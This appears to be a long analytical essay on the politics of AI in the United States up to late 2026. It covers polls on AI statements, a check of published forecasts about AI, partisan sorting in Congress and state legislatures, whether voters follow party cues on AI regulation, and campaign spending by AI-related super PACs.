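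Pope Leo XIV had the most support, with 60 per cent of respondents agreeing that those who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and develop systems with a "genuine reverence for life". Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. Altman's hopes for scientific progress had the support of 38 per cent, while 18 per cent were against. Thirty-five per cent agreed with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, about cutting red tape, and 21 per cent disagreed. Andreessen had the least support, with 32 per cent agreeing that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created and that spreading it is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreeing.

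The most extravagant praise did worst, and a fierce attack did worse than a call for care. This suggests that outbidding in either direction works poorly, at least with a general audience. But the quotations differed in subject as well as strength, and few people will object to moral discernment. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction. The institute has also campaigned against pre-emption, and it concentrated its survey on six states, five of them Republican, although respondents who complained of bias thought the questions favoured the industry.

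Social media users are a more partisan audience. Two fellows on a programme about AI and human reasoning compared posts on Bluesky, whose users lean left, with posts on Truth Social, whose users lean right. They collected about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts, then used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from a sample of 10,000 posts from each. On the topics both groups discussed, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement.

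Bluesky users were more hostile to AI than Truth Social users, but how much more is unclear. The write-up classed 64 per cent of Bluesky claims as "very negative", against 15 per cent on Truth Social, but a reader objected that the graph seemed to show most of the Bluesky claims as only somewhat negative. One of the researchers described the work as exploratory and the Truth Social data as poor. A single snapshot also cannot show whether either side hardened its views in response to the other.

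### Predictions checked in December 2026

Honest disagreement remains a good explanation for much of this. Koçak and colleagues traced the podcast guests' dispute over extinction mainly to disagreements about forecasts and causes, whereas values and definitions mattered more in disputes over AI companions. Time should help to settle disagreements about forecasts. The pessimists also gave slightly more premises for each conclusion, an average of 5.85 against the optimists' 5.47. People who were only trying to sound more alarming than their rivals would have little need for the extra premises.

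| Claim | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months is too short to make superhuman AI safe (Yudkowsky) | March 2023 | Correct, but easy to predict |
| Making it safe could well take thirty years (Yudkowsky) | March 2023 | Open until the 2050s |
| Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Not yet due |
| AI with "human-competitive intelligence" is imaginary (Gebru and colleagues) | March 2023 | Wrong for mathematics and much programming |
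| Current models are narrow, and none has improved itself in a sustained, autonomous way (El Louadi) | November 2025 | Wrong on narrowness; still true of fully autonomous improvement |

Gebru and colleagues were describing the AI of 2023, but they presented human-competitive systems as a fantasy. By December 2026, AI systems could match skilled people at much of mathematics and programming. The group's points about exploited workers and concentrated power still hold because they do not depend on AI being weak.

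The same progress makes El Louadi's description of current models as narrow look dated. His claim about self-improvement has held up better. AI now helps with the research that improves it, but people still direct that research, so the fully autonomous self-improvement he was looking for has not appeared. One of his arguments was weak from the start. He saw evidence of diminishing returns in the yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains on a test marked out of 100 have to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

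The amplifiers did somewhat better on this short list, mainly because their larger claims are not yet due or have no date. Yudkowsky did not say when everyone would die, so a year without catastrophe cannot refute his forecast. Andreessen's promise that AI will improve everything people care about is equally hard to refute. In the illustrative calculation about promises, there is no limit on the size of a bid that nobody can test, and undated forecasts are nearly impossible to test.

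A forum reader commenting on Yudkowsky's article in 2023 expected amplifiers to lose their audience if AI kept advancing for a few years and nothing terrible happened, because people would decide that the alarm had been false and ignore the next one. Yudkowsky still had an audience in February 2026, when he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss AI. Nobody appears to have measured whether people lose readers, donations or access after a failed forecast about AI. Sherman lost his job within weeks for talking about burning down laboratories, but it is hard to find anyone on either side who has lost a job for being wrong about the technology.

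## How AI became a party issue among legislators

In 2024, Republican and Democratic leaders in the House of Representatives appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI. All 24 backed its 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a news outlet in Washington. In June 2026, NOTUS sorted members of Congress by their public positions on AI and found that most of the Republicans were favourable and most of the Democrats were critical. Outbidding, in which politicians within each party compete to sound more enthusiastic or more alarmed, could produce this division, but parties can also take sides on a new issue without it.

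### How an issue acquires party sides

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. A party benefits when a campaign focuses on the issues it owns, so it talks about those and avoids the rest. In early 2026 neither American party owned AI. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 33 per cent thought neither party would handle AI well, 20 per cent favoured the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats.

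A party can also try to gain from an issue that nobody has fought over. Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, define an issue entrepreneur as a party that takes up a neglected issue and adopts a position far from the one mainstream parties share. This is risky because it can divide the party and put off voters, so it appeals mainly to parties that are losing on the old issues. *When dimensions collide* (De Vries and Hobolt, 2012) explains that these parties hope to attract new voters with a new issue.

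Hobolt and de Vries tested the idea on European integration in 14 party systems between 1984 and 2006. Losing parties were the most likely to take up the issue, but only when they were united on it and expected it to win votes. In a two-party system, the losing party is the one out of power, which from January 2025 was the Democrats.

*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) describes a longer process in which politicians divide over an issue first and voters follow later, if they notice the difference and care about it. In its example, racial desegregation, Republicans in Congress were more liberal than Democrats in 1945, and by 1980 the parties had changed places. Part of the change came from inside the Democratic Party, where northern liberals had won control from southerners by 1964. A party can therefore change sides because its leaders are replaced,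 even if no individual politician demands more than before.

None of these processes requires outbidding. An issue entrepreneur, for instance, breaks with the position other parties share rather than taking a more extreme version of it.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

AI had few associations with either party when state legislatures first took it up. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this early period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey and four case studies. In December 2021, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part.

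Sixty-five per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96 per cent wanted it managed carefully. The table shows where the parties agreed and disagreed.

| Position | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70 | 61 |
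| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |

The parties had similar views on general risks but differed widely on questions involving subjects they already disagreed about, such as policing, the armed forces or the size of government. When ranking the groups that policymakers should listen to, Republicans also placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, though, both parties ranked academics second.

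The researchers also looked for broader dimensions behind the answers, using the 91 legislators who had answered all twelve main questions. The most important dimension, which set innovation against ethics and regulation, accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and had little to do with party. A second dimension, which did reflect party, accounted for 21 per cent.

The survey is a weak basis for conclusions about all state legislators. Fewer than 2 per cent of those contacted replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators, and nobody from six states, including California and Texas, replied.

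The sample was also small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even in a random sample of that size, a gap between the parties would have to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The gaps on policing and weapons are about twice that. The nine-point gap on privacy is not significant but could still be real, so it is only weak evidence that the parties agreed.

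### Four triggers in three states

The case studies show what legislators did when they had a bill in front of them. Jacobson and colleagues examined the hearings, testimony and votes on four state laws from 2019 to 2022 that regulated AI. They looked for four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set the parties against each other:

- how supporters define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
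- who takes part in the debate
- which policy subsystem the bill falls into, meaning an established area such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own lobbyists and familiar arguments

Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that this problem was speculative or nonexistent. The Republican sponsor then stressed instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

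The bail industry also helped. Companies that insure bail lose customers when courts use software to release people without it, and the head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill. Jacobson and colleagues argue that an industry threatened by AI can lead Republicans to support regulation they might otherwise resist.

In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. One Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

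Colorado's two laws show how much can depend on who testifies. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

The next year, six academics supported a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition software by police and public schools. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the security industry's association and one from Clearview AI, which makes the software. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

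Jacobson and colleagues attribute part of that success to "subsystem shopping", in which supporters present a proposal as belonging to whichever policy area offers the least resistance. The Colorado bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a dispute about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The testimony recast a bill about defendants as one about government use of AI and won over some of the bill's critics.

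The cases make the four triggers plausible but cannot show which matters most, because the two Colorado bills differed in several ways. If the policy tool were decisive, the facial recognition bill should have lost Republican votes, since it was the tougher of the two. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe any that party conflict had killed.

Illinois comes closest to outbidding, because supporters of regulation asked for more in 2021 than in 2019. But the study doesn't describe them competing to demand more. One Democrat had argued that notice alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. That concern is reason enough to want a stronger law. Jacobson and colleagues call such early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak law as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to avoid a stronger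 one. The parties can then split over the next proposal even if neither has changed its aims.

### Congress from 2024 to 2026

Jacobson and colleagues think the period of cooperation ended as AI developers organised their lobbying and proposals became more demanding. Among local officials, however, the gap between the parties on regulating AI narrowed after ChatGPT's release. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

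The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Both parties moved in the same direction in a year when AI visibly improved, so they seem to have been responding more to events than to each other.

The change came later in Congress. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who took office in 2023, told NOTUS that much of the cooperation "ground to a halt" and that President Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. Vince Fong, a California Republican, said the president's leadership on AI was crucial. Trump's position gave Republicans a partisan cue, a signal of which side their party was on, and gave Democrats something to oppose.

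Members of both parties described AI as a race with China, but Roll Call found them drawing different policy conclusions. Republicans used the race to argue for less regulation, faster permits and more coal power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. By September 2026, lawmakers could agree on little about what to do, according to *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026).

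Republicans and Democrats still agreed on some narrower harms. The Take It Down Act, which bars people from publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2.

### What the NOTUS survey measured

For the June 2026 survey, a NOTUS journalist collected legislators' public statements and proposed bills. There was enough material to classify 256 senators and representatives, a little under half of Congress. (The party totals in the article add up to 255.) Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and less than 15 per cent were critical. Of the Democrats, nearly 60 per cent were critical and less than 15 per cent were positive.

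One can estimate the distance between the parties by scoring each positive member +1, each mixed member 0 and each critical member −1. The table treats the approximate percentages as exact.

| Party | Positive (%) | Mixed (%) | Critical (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 − 0.15 = +0.55 |
| Democrats | 15 | 25 | 60 | 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45 |

The parties' averages were about 1.0 apart, or about half the distance of 2 that would separate them if every Republican were positive and every Democrat critical.

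The journalist called the method "inherently subjective", and the categories are rough. Members who had sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards usually counted as critical, even though people can want safeguards for a technology they like. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored a bill to halt new data centres, has said that AI is not inherently bad. The survey also left out members who had said too little to classify, and their views may well be weaker or more mixed. If so, the gap between the full parties is smaller than 1.0.

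The journalist then emailed every member to check the classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. A dozen Democrats moved out of the critical category after anxious messages from congressional staff, who said the label oversimplified their employers' views. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a public event that failing to prepare for AI could lead to "a revolution", but his statement to NOTUS also praised the "tremendous innovation" that AI was bringing.

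Moving the dozen Democrats back would lower the party's average by only about 0.09, so the estimated distance barely depends on them. Their objections are more informative about competition inside the party. Their offices asked for a milder label, but if Democrats had been trying to outdo one another in criticising AI, those offices should have welcomed the original one.

But politicians may say different things to different audiences. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reaches potential donors, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told it that the industry's election spending obviously affects members of Congress. The same Democrats might have kept the critical label if they had been speaking to primary voters. Their caution also fits the theory of issue entrepreneurs, in which a losing party hesitates to take up an issue that divides it.

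Republicans seemed more comfortable with their side. Only one office asked for a change, and its staffer wanted the member moved from mixed to very positive.

### Sorting without higher bids

The score of 1.0 measures party sorting, or how consistently each party's members take the same side. Sorting can increase even when opinion in the whole legislature stays the same. Suppose a legislature has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and members change their minds or lose their seats between two dates as follows.

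| Date | Democrats: critical, mixed, positive | Republicans: critical, mixed, positive | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 10, 20 | 20, 10, 20 | 0 |
| Second | 35, 10, 5 | 5, 10, 35 | 1.2 |

The legislature has 40 members who are critical of AI, 20 with mixed views and 40 who are positive on both dates. The parties are now far apart, but this can happen without any member holding a more extreme view than members held before.

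The score would also miss any outbidding, because a senator who asks for safety tests one year and a complete ban the next counts as −1 both times. NOTUS also covered only one point in time. The task force is a poor baseline because party leaders chose its 24 members to work together.

The parties' existing ideologies are a simpler explanation for the sides they took. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed parliamentary speeches from 33 countries, including the United States, between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify how each speaker viewed the technology, then checked its results against human coders' judgments.

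Among speeches that took a clear view of AI, about 90 per cent of those from radical-left parties presented it as a threat to workers, while roughly 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. No party family talked about AI far more than the others.

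A pattern found in so many countries is hard to attribute to rivalry between particular American politicians. Parties seem to have fitted AI into what they already believed about business, workers and the state. But the study covers only speeches about work, and in them American legislators as a whole mostly emphasized opportunity. It cannot explain why Democrats in Congress became critical of AI more generally.

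Parties' positions on AI may depend partly on whether they are in power. Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties were somewhat more likely than governing parties to present AI as a threat and to favour regulation, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. This is consistent with the idea that responsibility for results makes politicians more cautious, but the study cannot show that holding office caused the difference.

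The evidence up to June 2026 therefore points to sorting, with little sign that members of either party were outbidding others in their own party. That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they intend to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres. The dates and texts of those bills will show whether members of the same party respond to each other's proposals by demanding more.

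## Whether voters follow their parties

By June 2026 most members of Congress had taken their party's side on AI, but their voters had not necessarily done the same. This matters for outbidding because a politician gains from a harder position only if supporters already want one or can come to want one.

### How opinion follows leaders

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how partisan cues shape opinion. Most people know little about most policies, so their opinions depend on which political messages reach them. People who follow politics closely hear more of these messages and are better at recognising which party each one comes from, so they can reject those from the other side. When a pollster asks for an opinion, people answer with whatever comes to mind, and for attentive party supporters that is mostly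 their own party's argument.

In an invented example, Democratic leaders call for strict rules on AI, and Republican leaders argue against them just as often.

| Party supporter | Hears a given message | Accepts own party's message, if heard | Accepts other party's message, if heard | Absorbs own party's message | Absorbs other party's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 8% |
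| Inattentive | 20% | 40% | 30% | 8% | 6% |

The last two columns show the chance of hearing a message multiplied by the chance of accepting it. Attentive supporters are 32 points more likely to absorb their own party's message than the other's, while the difference for inattentive supporters is only 2 points. If the leaders of both parties said the same thing, attentive supporters of both would move in the same direction and no gap would open.

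If cues from party leaders are driving opinion on AI, a partisan gap should appear after the leaders divide, and it should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pollsters rarely publish results by party and attention together, so the timing is easier to check. A gap may also appear because some people change party over AI, or because others trust the government less with any technology when the other party holds the White House.

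### Concern about AI

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew Research Center that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By 2025 that gap had disappeared, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

The parties may have agreed only briefly, as their positions crossed. The table sets Pew's 2025 result beside four others. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, asked about the future of humanity. YouGov asked about the speed of AI's progress (2026) and, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, about the seriousness of the risks. The October figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Fortune reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

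| View | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | April 2025 | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | About 75 | About 50 | About 25 |

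The two questions about speed are the most alike. On those, Democrats' concern barely differed between early June and October, while Republicans' was about 16 points lower in October. Cue theory would predict this. According to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), President Trump argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage, and in September he attacked the "doomers" online.

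But different pollsters asked the two questions. Only 1 per cent of the 1,604 adults in the YouGov (2026) sample said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8 per cent in October. Some of the apparent change among Republicans could therefore come from differences in question wording or sampling.

YouGov's polling is better evidence because it repeated the same question. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could bring about the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

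Only liberals' level of worry changed. If conservatives had simply followed Trump, their worry should have fallen. The two sets of percentages fit several other explanations. Advances in AI may have made everyone more worried, with Trump's optimism cancelling the effect among conservatives. Or conservatives may have ignored both, and liberals may have become more worried because a president they distrusted was in charge of the technology. Some people who were already worried may also have begun to call themselves liberals.

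### Regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the question. Eichen and colleagues asked about strict government regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the views of 1,330 surveyed adults, including 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, on what the government has done so far. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) gives voters' views on protecting the public interest.

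The other two polls each had 1,007 likely voters. In one, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review of the most advanced models before release. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has an interest in the answer. The other, *Trump and AI* (2026), was an online poll that asked people to choose between safety and innovation. Its results sheet lists no sponsor.

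| Position | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI strictly | April 2025 | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Protecting the public interest is the priority | May 2026 | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Government should formally review advanced models | June 2026 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |

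The 24-point gap in Annenberg's survey is too large to be due to chance, since sampling error on a difference between groups of that size is about 7 points. But it may reflect opinions of Trump as much as opinions of AI. In the full results, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 7 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats thought the government had done too much. But 39 per cent of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, compared with 14 per cent of Democrats. A Republican who wants firm rules might still give that answer out of confidence in the administration.

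Trust in the government follows the same pattern. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Annenberg found that 57 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their own area.

Eichen and colleagues concluded that party had no significant effect on support for regulation, despite the 12-point gap in their poll. Their analysis controlled for age, income, race, ideology and other factors. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The analysis suggests that party adds little to predicting a person's support once their ideology is known, but Democratic and Republican voters still differed.

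The institute's June result is weaker evidence that Republicans would support rules their leaders oppose. Eight days before the poll began, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review, so the proposal resembled something he had just endorsed. A question about testing in the AI Policy Institute (2026) poll also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, which voters in both parties are likely to take seriously.

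In September, a Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support that high limits how far the parties can differ. If a third of the respondents were Republicans, and everyone who withheld support was one of them, 58 per cent of Republicans would still have supported the requirement.

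The same reasoning is much less informative about fear of AI. In that poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The share among Republicans could be anywhere from 19 per cent to the same as among Democrats.

Partisan gaps are wider where AI overlaps with an older dispute between the parties. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In the October poll, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. State legislators showed a similar pattern in 2021, when they divided by party over policing and weapons but not over general risk.

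### Whether Republicans know Trump's position

Many Republicans seem not to have noticed Trump's cue on AI, and a cue has no effect on people who have not noticed it. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 42 per cent of Republicans thought Trump prioritised innovation, 28 per cent thought he prioritised safety, and 30 per cent were unsure. Among Democrats, 63 per cent said innovation.

Other Republicans put safety first while thinking that Trump put innovation first. They made up at least 15 per cent of Republicans, since 73 per cent held the first view and 42 per cent the second (73 + 42 − 100). The true share could be as high as 42 per cent. Trump's popularity among his own voters has also carried over only partly to AI. In the same poll, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI. Most of the rest were unsure about his handling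 of AI, and only 18 per cent disapproved.

Once those unsure Republicans learn his view, they could adopt it or decide that he is wrong. Democrats needed less information to form an opinion, and 86 per cent disapproved of his AI policy, compared with 95 per cent who disapproved of him in general.

### Views of AI companies

Voters' opinions of AI companies have split by party more clearly than their opinions of AI. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of well-known companies by reputation (The Washington Times, 2026), OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction.

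Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the industry, so the timing fits voters taking cues from their parties, but it fits other explanations too. The newspaper mentions OpenAI's turn towards profit, which may have bothered Democrats more than Republicans, and Elon Musk, who owns X, is a partisan figure. The newspaper also claims that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but a 12-point gap does not establish that.

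Anthropic is the exception because a party leader attacked it by name. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's reputation scores among Democrats and Republicans differed by only 1 point, whereas Democrats should have rated it much higher if Republicans had followed that cue closely. The attack may have cancelled the advantage that other AI companies had among Republicans, or few people may have heard about the attack. Anthropic was first ranked in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

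### Which party voters trust

If voters were taking sides with their parties, they would probably also have a firm idea of where the parties stand. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On regulating AI, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, though only a point narrower than the gap on prescription drug prices. AI also drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 per cent. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, concluded that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

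Neither party had a clear advantage among voters on AI by the autumn. In April, 51 per cent of the 1,001 voters polled by Fox News (2026) preferred the Democrats on the issue and 46 per cent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September put Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 per cent, also within the margin of error.

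Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42 to 29 per cent in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and another 29 per cent saw no difference or had no opinion. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters, also gave the Democrats a significant advantage in September. But most adults in the October AP-NORC poll thought neither party had an advantage.

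The Democrats' 13-point lead in the Quinnipiac poll was almost the same as their 12-point lead in voting intentions for the House, so it may reflect the Republicans' unpopularity more than anything Democrats had said about AI. But in the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. The polls probably disagree partly because they differed in how easily respondents could decline to choose. Rothschild said the Democrats lacked a unified plan, which would leave even attentive supporters without a clear position to adopt.

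Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, a finding more useful to a politician than any of these leads. A preference that common gives candidates in both parties a reason to support such guardrails. A Republican who tried to outbid colleagues in enthusiasm for fast development would be at odds with most Republican voters, but might still please donors or Trump.

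### Experiments on party cues

An experiment can separate the effect of a cue from everything else that changes opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to three groups and describe the same policy to each. They tell the first group nothing about Trump's view, the second that he supports the policy, and the third that he opposes it. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference in opinion between Republicans in these groups must come from the cue.

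Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on an AI policy, so the nearest evidence concerns other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on an imaginary American free trade agreement and varied which parties supported it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favoured it. Voters could respond the same way to AI policy, since AI is also a technical subject with which most people have little direct experience. But trade has divided politicians for far longer, and a person who fears losing a job to AI may care less about what a party leader thinks.

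Some polls have presented the arguments without the party label. A University of Maryland survey (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported five proposals for regulating AI. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more divided, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

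Trump makes both of these arguments, which did not persuade most voters on their own. They might be more persuasive when attributed to him, and an experiment could test this. If 64 per cent of Republicans support reviews of advanced models when they hear no cue, researchers would need only about 375 Republicans in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point fall in support.

In a trial registered in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) plans to randomly assign 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity, or neither. All participants will then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and answer questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. They will not be told where any party stands, so the trial will not test whether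 voters follow their parties, despite what its title suggests.

Wang suggests that the same person may respond to AI differently as, for example, a worker and as a member of a cultural group. If so, politicians could change opinion without announcing a position, by changing which identity voters have in mind. The registration describes the design but contains no results. With 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between two groups. A difference in how the treatments affect people with different identities would have to be about 0.49 standard deviations to be detected as reliably. The trial could easily miss effects as small as those in the experiments on radical flanks, which were about 0.14.

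### Left and right in other countries

If Americans disagree about AI because of what their leaders say, voters on the left and right might agree in countries where parties have not divided over it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in their aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international).

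People chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation. Their position on the left–right scale predicted neither their support for regulating AI nor the kind of rules they preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government rules more strongly. Their views depended instead on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them.

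This is good evidence that economic ideology does not divide opinion on AI everywhere. It is weaker evidence about parties, because the researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. For this part of the analysis they also combined the seven countries, including China, which has no competing parties to send cues. Americans made up 14 per cent of the sample, so a ten-point difference between left and right that existed only in the United States would appear as only about 1.4 points in the combined results.

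Studies of single countries have found more division. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which used a representative German survey from 2023, found that political alignment was one of the strongest influences on support for legal requirements. In Britain, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see benefits across a range of AI applications. Those results could reflect cues from parties, or views that people on each side already held about business and the state. The parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analysed divided along similar lines, so researchers would need to survey the same voters before and after their parties took a position to learn whether the voters' views or the parties' positions came first.

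## Campaign money from rival AI groups

Most American voters say they prefer candidates who would regulate AI more strictly. A politician who agrees with them may still avoid proposing new rules if a wealthy group is likely to spend millions attacking anyone who does. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs and several smaller groups tried to change what politicians could expect to gain or lose by taking a position on AI.

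### How money becomes a bid

A donor funds a group that pays for advertisements to help or hurt a candidate, and other politicians learn what might happen to them. The effect on those politicians can matter more to the donor than the seat, because one new member of the House has little influence over legislation. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, made this point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She expected the winning side to use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates".

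The cryptocurrency industry provided the model for the AI groups' campaign spending. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the industry spent more than $130 million through super PACs in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Two senators whose campaigns it had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, later voted for landmark cryptocurrency legislation. The industry may have picked candidates who already agreed with it, so those votes don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told ArcaMax that the crypto industry had found "no substitute for building up political power". Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, now co-leads Leading the Future.

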